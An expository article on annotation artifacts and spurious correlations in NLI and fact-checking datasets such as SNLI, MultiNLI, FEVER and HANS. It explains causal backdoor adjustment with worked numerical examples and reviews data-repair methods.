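# Spurious correlations from annotation artifacts in language models, and backdoor adjustment as a remedy

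## Shortcuts, confounders and the backdoor adjustment

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts, or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). In SNLI, a large English NLI dataset, one item has the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" and the hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", and is labelled as a contradiction. A careful reader reaches this label by comparing the two sentences, since a person who sells sticks takes money for them, but a classifier can predict it from the word "not" alone, because a negation word in an SNLI hypothesis is a strong sign of contradiction.

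Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) use this item as an illustration in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* and trace the pattern to how the dataset was made. Crowd workers saw a premise and wrote a hypothesis to fit each label, and negating the premise is a quick way to write a contradiction. In the data behind *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), every example containing "nobody is" or "nobody has" is labeled contradiction, as when "A boy in a large pool" becomes "Nobody is in a pool". Each of these examples is correct on its own. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, the fault lies in the distribution of the sample, so proofreading items one by one would not find it.

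Language models trained on labelled text often learn such cues and then fail on text where the cue no longer predicts the label. One family of remedies comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that distinguishes a variable's effects from things merely correlated with it. Backdoor adjustment involves recording the variable responsible for the correlation, predicting the label separately within each of its values, and averaging those predictions with weights that do not depend on the text.

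### Spurious correlations, artifacts and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is an association between a text feature and a label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task and may fail elsewhere. An annotation artifact is a spurious correlation that arose from how people wrote, labelled or collected the dataset. Both terms describe data, whereas a shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model uses to make predictions. Finding an artifact in a dataset therefore does not establish that any particular model depends on it.

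Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate a shortcut with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions no longer matched the categories, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Test data from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution, and other test data are called out-of-distribution. Only the out-of-distribution pictures could reveal the shortcut, because in all the others location and shape indicate the same category.

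Researchers do not fully agree on what "spurious" should mean. In statistics, it usually means that two variables are correlated but neither causes the other, and such a correlation can be reliable. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not change the light, but their stable relationship could still be useful for prediction.

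Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a dataset whose reviewers happen to like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive sentiment. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually doesn't change the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. The correlation between "pizza" and positive sentiment is therefore both non-causal and fragile. Eisenstein argues that these two properties tend to occur together, because the frequencies of words and topics change from one domain to the next while the meanings of words mostly stay the same.

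Eisenstein argues against a stricter view, proposed by Matt Gardner and colleagues in 2021, that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious because context can always reverse what the word contributes. The objection uses a small probabilistic grammar that generates sentences about restaurants. For no word in this grammar to be informative about sentiment, pizza and sushi must be praised equally often, and negated and plain verbs must be equally common in positive and negative sentences. A larger grammar would have to meet many more such conditions, so in real text the strict view counts nearly every word as spuriously correlated with the label. No statistic computed from the data alone can then pick out the dangerous correlations, because doing so requires knowledge of the task.

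Negation doesn't fit neatly into any of these views. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label from features on which the label partly depends, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. The "not" in the bamboo-stick hypothesis is of the second kind, because without it the sentence no longer contradicts the premise. A good NLI model therefore has to use negation together with the premise, and a remedy that made the model insensitive to "not" would also harm it.

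### Why standard training picks up the cue

Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, chooses the model f with the smallest average error on the pooled training data:

minimise over f: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a text, yᵢ its label, n the number of examples, and ℓ a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Minimizing the sum favors any feature that lowers it, whether that feature defines the label or merely accompanies it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes machines as "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data", and proposes instead to find a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Environments are subsets of the training data between which the strength of a spurious correlation varies.

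Average accuracy also hides the errors that a shortcut causes. MultiNLI is a successor to SNLI with text from many genres. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that in one training set drawn from it, only 1,521 of the 206,175 examples are entailments with a negation word. A model that got all of these wrong would lose less than 0.75 percentage points of training accuracy. Many researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy on any group defined by label and feature. With standard training on MultiNLI, the worst group tends to be neutral pairs with negation, so the rarest group is not always the one with the lowest accuracy.

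A model may learn the cue without learning the real task, because the cue is often easier. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, note that non-causal features are often shallow ones, which a network can learn in its first few layers or early in training. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) gives theoretical support for this concern. It shows that even on a simple data model with both core and spurious features, standard training of a two-layer convolutional network fails to learn the core features. That network is far simpler than a language model, so the result shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it does.

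More data does not reliably help. Geirhos and colleagues observe that large and varied datasets still contain systematic biases. A cue that holds throughout a collection process will also hold in a larger sample from the same process. The problem also arises in newer kinds of language model training. According to *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents that learn when to call external tools through reinforcement learning can come to associate tool calls with cues irrelevant to whether the tool is needed.

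### Text, label and confounder in a causal graph

A causal account of spurious correlations needs a third variable, Z. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines a correlation as spurious when Z is informative about both the text and the label in the training data, but the dependence between Z and the label is not guaranteed to hold elsewhere. Its running example is a program that predicts a diagnosis from clinical notes. Hospitals differ in writing style and in how common the condition is, so a phrase typical of one hospital improves prediction on the pooled notes, even if it does not help tell patients apart within any single hospital.

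A causal graph represents such a story as a diagram. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first may influence the second. *Causal Diagrams* and most of the literature call the diagram a directed acyclic graph because no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. The analyst makes the strongest claims by leaving arrows out. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) locates the substantive assumptions in these omissions, since leaving out an arrow means assuming that one variable has no direct effect on another.

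The basic case has three nodes, the text X, the label Y and a variable Z such as the hospital, with arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. Z is a confounder, a variable that influences both the text and the label and so makes them correlate. A path is any route between two nodes, whichever way its arrows point. Text and label are connected by the direct path X → Y and by X ← Z → Y, which is a backdoor path because it links them through an arrow pointing into the text. The backdoor path produces an association between text and label even though X does not influence Y along it. Holding Z fixed removes that association. In practice, stratification does this by dividing the data into groups by the value of Z and analysing or training within each group.

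Holding a variable fixed can also create a spurious association. A collider is a node where two arrows on a path meet, as in X → C ← Y. Such a path carries no association until we condition on C. For example, a website might feature only reviews that are long or enthusiastic. Length and enthusiasm may be unrelated among all reviews, but every short featured review is enthusiastic, so a model trained on the featured reviews would learn to associate shortness with praise.

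Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019) catalogue cases of this sort in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*. In one, the path is X ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y, with U₁ and U₂ unrecorded. Adjusting for Z creates a bias that did not exist before, even though Z correlates with both text and label and may well precede them in time, as a confounder would. The three also warn against adjusting for a mediator, a variable M in X → M → Y through which X affects Y. If M is the complaint that a text expresses, adjusting for it removes the signal that a complaint classifier should use.

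Pearl's backdoor criterion is a test for whether a set of variables Z is suitable for adjustment. It has two parts:

- no member of Z descends from X, so no route along the arrows leads from X to any of them;
- Z blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X.

A set of variables Z blocks a path if Z contains a non-collider on that path, or if the path has a collider and Z contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants. The hospital in the basic graph satisfies the backdoor criterion because it does not descend from the text and it blocks the only backdoor path. Backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model, are unrelated to backdoor adjustment.

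The arrow X → Y is a debatable assumption for text. Eisenstein notes that the label can be seen as coming from an annotator who reads the text, or from a writer who may have had the label in mind while composing it. Liu and colleagues find that recent methods built on backdoor adjustment implicitly treat the label as following from information in the input, as in the annotator's case. The writer's case seems closer to the truth for SNLI, because the worker knew the label before writing the hypothesis. On that view the arrow runs Y → X. It points into X and has no intermediate node, so no choice of Z can block it and the backdoor criterion fails. Editing a hypothesis afterwards would not change the label that the worker had set out to fit. Averaging over some Z might still make a classifier more robust, but the result would not be the causal effect of text on label.

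### What changing the weights does

An ordinary classifier estimates P(Y|X), the probability of the label among texts like X. The rules of probability allow one to split this by the value of Z:

P(Y|X) = Σ_z P(Y|X, z) P(z|X)

Each term weights the prediction for one value of Z by the probability of that value given the text.

The causal question is what the label would be if someone set the text to X from outside, whatever its source. The notation for this is do(X). Pearl represents such an intervention by deleting every arrow into X and leaving the rest of the graph as it was. With Z → X gone, the text carries no information about Z, so the weight P(z|X) becomes plain P(z). The prediction within each value of Z does not change, because holding Z fixed had already blocked the backdoor path. If Z satisfies the backdoor criterion, then

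P(Y|do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y|X, z) P(z)

Backdoor adjustment means computing this sum: predicting within each value of the confounder, then averaging with the confounder's overall frequencies as weights.

The two formulas differ only in the weight. Under P(z|X), a text affects the prediction both through its connection to the label within each source and as evidence of which source it came from, which brings in that source's label rate. Weighting by P(z) removes the effect of the evidence about the source. Geirhos and colleagues describe an X-ray classifier that relied almost entirely on this kind of evidence. It could identify hospital systems with near-perfect accuracy, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with each hospital's rate of pneumonia. Its predictions were reasonably good even though it had learned little about pneumonia, but it performed surprisingly poorly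 on scans from new hospitals.

Pearl's formula was meant to estimate effects, such as that of soil fumigants on oat yields when farmers choose which plots to treat. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, instead use it in text classification, aiming for a classifier that stays accurate when the relation between the confounder and the label changes after training. This change is called confounding shift. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (2023) writes it as P_train(Y|Z) ≠ P_test(Y|Z), where Z is the text's provenance. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) also treats provenance as the confounder, with each clinical note coming from one of two sources.

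### A worked example with two sources

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 texts from source A and 1,000 from source B. In A, 80% of the texts are positive and 90% contain a certain word. In B, 20% are positive and 10% contain the word. Within each source the word and the label are independent.

| Source | Texts with the word | Positive among them | Texts without the word | Positive among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
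| A | 900 | 720 | 100 | 80 |
| B | 100 | 20 | 900 | 180 |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 740 | 1,000 | 260 |

Within A a text is positive with probability 0.8 whether or not the word is there, and within B with probability 0.2. The pooled row looks quite different. Of the 1,000 texts with the word, 900 come from A, so the weights P(z|word) are 0.9 and 0.1:

P(positive|word) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Adjustment replaces these weights with the overall shares of the two sources, which are equal:

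P(positive|do(word)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50

For texts without the word, the pooled figure is 0.26 and the adjusted figure is again 0.50. After adjustment, the word makes no difference, which is correct because it made no difference within either source.

The sources might swap their label rates at test time, so that A is 20% positive and B is 80% positive, while the word stays as common in each as before. The rule "positive if the word is present, negative if not" would then be right for 26% of the test texts, down from 74% of the training texts. The adjusted prediction would be right 50% of the time both before and after the swap. Without a swap, adjustment loses 24 points of accuracy, so the case for it depends on a judgement that the sources' label rates may change.

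Adjustment looks more useful when the texts also contain a word relevant to the task than when the classifier has only the first word to use. Suppose a second word, say "excellent", appears in 70% of positive and 30% of negative texts in both sources, independently of the first word once source and label are fixed. The best classifier on the pooled data still follows the first word whenever the two disagree, because a text with the first word but without "excellent" is positive with probability 0.55. Its accuracy is therefore 74% before the swap and 26% after. Adjustment lowers the probability for that same text to about 0.36, so the classifier follows "excellent" instead. Its accuracy is then 70% in both conditions, which is four points lower than without adjustment before the swap and 44 points higher after it.

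We can compute these sums only because each source contains texts with the word and texts without it, a requirement statisticians call positivity. If the word never occurred in B, there would be no data for estimating P(Y|word, B), and a model could only extrapolate. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* lists positivity as a continuing difficulty when estimating the effect of text. A single word may occur in every source, but a whole document combines many features, and the more closely that combination identifies the document's source, the less evidence there is about what label the document would have had in another source.

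## SNLI: labels that can be read from one sentence

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI and included the instructions given to its workers, so we can trace some of the dataset's artifacts to particular lines of those instructions. About 2,500 workers on Mechanical Turk were shown photo captions, which served as the premises, without the photos. For each caption, they wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. These became the entailed, neutral and contradictory hypotheses, so the three labels are almost equally common among SNLI's 570,152 pairs.

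The instructions gave sample answers for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field". The true one was "There are animals outdoors", the possible one "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and the false one "The pets are sitting on a couch".

In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) followed nearly the same procedure to build MultiNLI. The premises of its 433,000 pairs come from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls, travel guides and government reports. The training set and the "matched" test set cover the same five genres, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

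Both teams also checked their labels. About 57,000 SNLI pairs each got labels from four more people, and at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of those pairs.

### The workers' habits

Workers had to write the same three kinds of sentence repeatedly, and Gururangan and colleagues suggest that the workers adopted shortcuts for each. To write an entailment, a worker could remove detail. "A soccer game with multiple males playing" became "Some men are playing a sport", and the caption about the woman selling bamboo sticks became "There are at least three people on a loading dock". Words such as "outdoors", "animal" and "instrument" are therefore signs of entailment.

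For a neutral hypothesis, workers often added a purpose or cause that the caption did not state, as in "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family". They also added unstated details with adjectives such as "tall" and "sad". For a contradiction, they negated the premise or described something incompatible with almost any activity. For example, one worker read that a man was inspecting a uniform and wrote "The man is sleeping".

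The annotators' writing strategies also affected sentence length. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words and punctuation marks) are neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise in 8.8% of entailments, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs.

Gururangan and colleagues think the sample answers primed the workers, since "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause all appear in them. This is plausible, but the captions often describe dogs and outdoor scenes, so some of these words would probably have been common anyway.

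### Classifiers that never see the premise

Gururangan and colleagues measured how well the hypotheses alone predict the labels by training a fastText classifier on them, which treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, compared with about 35% for the most common label. The two MultiNLI scores are close because the mismatched set changes the genre of the premise but not the way workers wrote hypotheses. A model can therefore do well on unfamiliar genres and still depend on the workers' habits.

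Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten datasets with a neural sentence encoder. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets, with the largest gains on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two for which people had written hypotheses to fit a given label. It did no better on the other four, where people judged existing sentence pairs or a program generated them.

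A model can score well without the premise even when the dataset has no annotation artifact. In one of the ten datasets the encoder reached 86.6% against a baseline of 65.4%, but many of the hypotheses resembled "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which can be judged from the meanings of the words alone. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias, because the pattern holds in the world as well as in the dataset.

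The score also depends on the classifier. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports only 57.7% on SNLI without the premise, while *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) reports 72% with BERT, a pretrained language model. Any single score is best read as a lower bound on how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels.

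Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into an easy subset, containing the pairs that fastText had labelled correctly, and a hard subset, containing the rest. Three strong NLI models of the time, all with access to the premise, scored between 84.7% and 86.5% on the full SNLI test set, at least 92.4% on the easy subset, and between 69.4% and 72.7% on the hard one. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on artifacts.

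The models also used more than fastText's cues. A model that used only those cues would get every hard pair wrong, so a score of about 70% on those pairs must come from the premise or from subtler cues. Proebsting and Poliak cite later work by Srikanth and Rudinger, who found that NLI models use the premise even when they could do well without it.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) built a stricter test in *HypoNLI*. They identified word patterns that occur with one label in more than 80% of the SNLI training hypotheses containing them, then made a hard subset of pairs in which every such pattern points to a wrong label. InferSent, an older sentence encoder, scored 58.9% on this subset and 97.2% on pairs where the patterns point to the right label. The pretrained model RoBERTa scored 75.8% and 98.9%. Pretraining narrowed the gap from 38 points to 23.

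### Fact-checking without the evidence

The same problem occurs in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. A model receives a claim and some text from Wikipedia, and decides whether the text supports the claim, refutes it or does not settle it. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone. It reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 69.7% for a leading system that also read the evidence.

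Annotators had produced false claims by altering true ones, often with a negation. About 20% of the training claims are labelled "refutes", but 83% of the occurrences of "did not" are in claims with that label. Knowledge of the world might also help, since some claims are recognisably false without evidence. To estimate its contribution, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler claim-only model with pretrained word vectors and again with random ones. The accuracies were 57.3% and 54.1% respectively, so knowledge stored in the word vectors explains little of the result.

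Schuster and colleagues then built FEVER-Symmetric, a test set in which the claim alone does not predict the label. One original item pairs the claim "Aristotle spent time in Athens" with evidence that he stayed at Plato's Academy there. They wrote a second claim, "Aristotle did not visit Athens", and a second piece of evidence saying that he never went. Each claim agrees with its own evidence and conflicts with the other, so pairing both claims with both pieces of evidence gives two supported pairs and two refuted ones. Each claim, and every phrase in it, therefore appears once with each label.

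BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on the ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.3% on the 956 pairs of this set, where guessing would give 50%. Schuster and colleagues conjecture that bias in the training data caused the drop. Much of the new evidence is also false, and BERT was trained on Wikipedia before FEVER, so part of the drop may have occurred because the evidence contradicted what BERT had already learned.

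FEVER-Symmetric leaves out claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) observes that earlier studies mostly looked for cues in claims and hypotheses, and it examines artifacts from how datasets construct this third class.

### Measuring an artifact

A word gives a label away if the two occur together more often than they would by chance. Gururangan and colleagues measure this with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

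PMI(w, l) = log [ p(w, l) / (p(w) p(l)) ] = log [ p(l|w) / p(l) ]

Here w is a word or phrase and l is a label. PMI is zero if the word carries no information about the label, and positive if the label is more likely when the word is present. PMI is unreliable for rare words, because a word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, gets the highest possible score for that label. Gururangan and colleagues therefore add 100 to every count. A word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, then counts as 105 contradictions out of 305, which is close to the one third expected by chance.

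Schuster and colleagues use local mutual information (LMI), which multiplies the same logarithm by the frequency of the combination:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log [ p(l|w) / p(l) ]

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* argues that LMI favours common phrases too much, and proposes log-frequency LMI (LF-LMI) instead:

LF-LMI(w, l) = log count(w, l) × log [ p(l|w) / p(l) ]

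According to Potts, one of SNLI's creators, 183,187 of the 549,367 SNLI training pairs with an agreed label are contradictions, so p(contradiction) is 0.333. The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions. Using natural logarithms, its PMI with the contradiction label is ln(1/0.333) = 1.10. Its LMI, with the raw count in place of the probability, is 1,784 × 1.10, or about 1,960. Its LF-LMI is ln(1,784) × 1.10, or about 8.2.

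| Phrase | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | PMI | LMI (raw counts) | LF-LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody is | 1,784 | 100% | 1.10 | 1,960 | 8.2 |
| nobody has | 340 | 100% | 1.10 | 370 | 6.4 |
| in the | 33,127 | 42% | 0.23 | 3,210 | 2.2 |

PMI is the same for "nobody is" and "nobody has", although the first is five times as common. LMI ranks "in the" highest. The difference between 42% and 33% for "in the" is far too large to be chance over 33,127 occurrences, and a classifier can exploit it, although the proposal for LF-LMI treats the ranking as noise. LF-LMI seems better for finding phrases that reflect a worker's formula for writing hypotheses, while LMI also picks up weak cues that matter because they are so common.

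### Repairing the data

SNLI has no obvious recorded confounder to adjust for, so the repairs to SNLI and FEVER change how often a phrase occurs with each label.

Gururangan and colleagues warn against the simplest option, deleting the easy examples from the training set, and suggest balancing the artifacts across labels instead. Removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, creating a new artifact. Models also learn real inferences from the easy examples, such as that a dog is an animal.

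Liu, Zheng and colleagues deleted training data more selectively, removing pairs whose hypotheses contained a pattern strongly tied to one label. They then rebalanced the labels and compared the result with a random sample of the same size. They mostly chose phrases such as "There are no" over single words, to remove the workers' phrasing while keeping the vocabulary.

With a threshold of 80%, about two thirds of SNLI's training data remained. ESIM, a neural NLI model, then scored 70.9% on the hard subset, compared with 67.9% after random deletion and 68.2% with all the data. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.1% on the easy subset and from 87.6% to 86.2% on the full test set. The gap between easy and hard pairs narrowed by about eight points, but two thirds of that came from lower accuracy on the easy pairs. The hard subset has only 327 pairs, so the gain over training on all the data is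 about nine pairs. The same threshold brought no gain over the full data on MultiNLI.

A stricter threshold of 50% left only 4% of SNLI's training data. The gap shrank to about nine points, but ESIM's accuracy fell to 53.8% on the hard subset and 65.3% overall. Most hypotheses contain some phrase that occurs more often with one label, so deleting such examples soon leaves little training data.

Schuster and colleagues kept all of FEVER and changed the weights of the examples. Each example i gets a weight 1 + αᵢ, and the weights come from

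minimise over α: Σⱼ max_c bⱼᶜ + λ‖α‖

where bⱼᶜ is the weighted share of label c among claims that contain phrase j. The first term is smallest when every phrase is spread evenly over the labels, and the second keeps the weights from growing too large. After reweighting, the share of "refutes" among claims with "did not" fell from 83% to 35%. BERT's accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric rose only from 58.3% to 61.6%, however, and on the ordinary claims it fell from 86.2% to 84.6%. Balancing individual phrases evidently leaves most of the problem in place, perhaps because BERT can combine many weaker cues. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists a higher score of 66.25% on the same test for a method that changes the training objective instead of the data.

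*No More Distractions* (Chen, 2024) adds duplicate training pairs to SNLI. The method scores each word by how far its label distribution departs from an even split, relative to the variation expected by chance at that word's frequency. It then duplicates pairs in which the ten highest-scoring words occur with their less common labels. Because a pair can contain several of these words, associated with different labels, the algorithm adds a few copies for each word in turn and recalculates how many more are needed.

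This added 47,428 pairs to the training set, an increase of 8.6%. The accuracy of ELECTRA-small, a compact pretrained model, rose from 89.15% to 89.67%. That is about 50 more correct test answers out of about 10,000, which could be chance variation between training runs. The results for single words are more informative. For test pairs with "outdoors", accuracy rose from 83% to 91% when the label was not the word's usual one, but fell from 98% to 91% when it was. Hundreds of other cues remain, and some are strong. The highest score for any word fell only from 80, for "sleeping", to 58, for "control".

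Copying existing pairs cannot help when a phrase never occurs with another label, as with "nobody is". The December 2025 method behind LF-LMI instead has a language model write the missing examples. The model takes training pairs that contain one of the 20 highest-scoring phrases for each label and edits the premise as little as possible to change the label, leaving the hypothesis unchanged. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", the model changed the premise to put two boys on a trampoline indoors, which turned an entailment into a contradiction. Two language models then checked each edit, and only edits that both approved went into the data.

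Training on these pairs alone lowered ELECTRA-small's accuracy on the original SNLI task from 89.4% to 84.1%. The method therefore mixes the 29,262 original and edited examples with an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, newly sampled on each pass through the data. With this mix, accuracy fell only to 88.4%. Consistency, the share of test items for which the model labelled both the original and the edited pair correctly, rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. A model that ignores the premise scores zero on this measure because it gives both pairs the same label.

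This gain is much larger than those from the other repairs, but it was measured on a test that closely resembles the training data. The same procedure produced both from the same kinds of phrase, so we cannot infer from the result how the model handles other artifacts. The edits also never turn a pair into a neutral one. In the edited test data, "nobody is" occurs equally often with entailment and contradiction but never with neutral, so a model can still use the phrase to rule out neutral.

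### Data written by language models

Examples written by a language model may contain artifacts of their own. Proebsting and Poliak had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, using the dataset's original instructions. BERT classifiers given only these hypotheses predicted the label correctly 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% for hypotheses written by people.

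The models' hypotheses were highly repetitive. "Swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's 133,629 training pairs, and the word "swimming" appears in roughly a third of its contradictions. In Mistral's data, hypotheses with the capitalised word "There" are entailments 99% of the time, which may echo the sample answer "There are animals outdoors". Some of the patterns match those in the crowd workers' hypotheses. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the human-written data scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, well above its score on SNLI itself.

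The comparison puts the models at some disadvantage. Each request covered a single premise, so a model could not follow the advice in SNLI's FAQ against reusing a sentence. Proebsting and Poliak also used only one prompt and did no filtering, and all three models date from 2023. More recent evidence suggests that repetition persists, at least in other tasks. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) found many near-duplicates in model-written sentiment data, though it did not test for give-away words.

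*SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of only 21% to 29% without the premise, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. These scores are weaker evidence against annotation artifacts than they seem, because the two language models tested apparently answered from a prompt without training on the dataset's hypotheses, so they could not learn which words go with which label there, as Gururangan's and Poliak's classifiers could on their datasets.

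Model-written data can still be useful for training. According to *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025), Hosseini and colleagues had language models write both premises and hypotheses across many domains, and models trained on this data generalised better to new domains. Proebsting and Poliak, by contrast, kept SNLI's captions and its single set of instructions, so variety in the premises and prompts may matter more than whether a person or a model writes the examples.

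## HANS: sentence structure as a cue for entailment

Most of the cues in SNLI and FEVER are words or phrases within a single sentence. MultiNLI also contains a cue that depends on both sentences. If every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the pair is usually an entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,419 such pairs in the training set, of which 2,158 (89%) are entailments.

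The workers' habits probably explain this. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) suggest that workers saved effort by reusing the premise's words when writing a true sentence. They usually introduced new words when writing the other two kinds of hypothesis. To write a non-entailment using only the premise's words, a worker had to rearrange them, as in the rare training pair "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

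The 261 counterexamples are weaker evidence than their number suggests. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning an extra cue about negation, while still treating overlap as a sign of entailment everywhere else. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) count 727 counterexamples in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, perhaps because they split text into words differently, but even 727 is under 0.2% of the training set.

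### Three heuristics and a test for them

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on MultiNLI follow one or more of three heuristics. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails every hypothesis built from its words, in any order. Under the subsequence heuristic, it entails every unbroken run of words within it. Under the constituent heuristic, it entails every complete grammatical unit within it, such as a subordinate clause. The second heuristic is a special case of the first, and the third is a special case of the second, so the counts below overlap.

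| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly judged as entailed | MultiNLI pairs in favour | MultiNLI pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

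Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), consists of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, with 1,000 pairs per template. Each heuristic gives the right answer on five templates and the wrong answer on five others. One template for the subsequence heuristic pairs the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" with the hypothesis "The actor ran". Half of the pairs are entailments, so a model that always follows the heuristics scores 50%.

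McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, because a model could otherwise reject a hypothesis such as "The book read the student" just because it is absurd. For templates that depend on a particular use of a verb, they kept only verbs that occur at least 50 times in each relevant use in the MultiNLI training set.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction is often unclear for these sentences. "The actor was helped by the judge" suggests that the actor did not help the judge, but leaves open the possibility that the actor did. Models trained on MultiNLI still choose among three labels, and both "neutral" and "contradiction" count as non-entailment.

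### Near-perfect and near-zero scores

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order, ESIM processes words in sequence, and SPINN combines phrases according to a grammatical parse. The fourth model, BERT, was already pretrained, and they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on MultiNLI. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column is the average of the six HANS scores.

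| Model | MultiNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | HANS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 55 |

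The models answered "entailment" almost every time. Their averages look like those of a model that guesses, but guessing would get about half of the pairs right in every column. BERT did somewhat better than the others on the overlap cases, but unevenly. It got 39% right when the premise joined two nouns with "and", and none when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

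The sentences are not easy for people either. Crowd workers who passed attention checks averaged 76%, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in another study, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so difficulty alone would not produce the models' one-sided errors.

MultiNLI's own test data could not reveal the problem, because they were written in the same way as the training data and counterexamples are just as rare in them. At the training set's rate, the 9,815 pairs in the matched development set would include about seven counterexamples, or 18 by Tu and colleagues' count. A model could get all of them wrong and lose less than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

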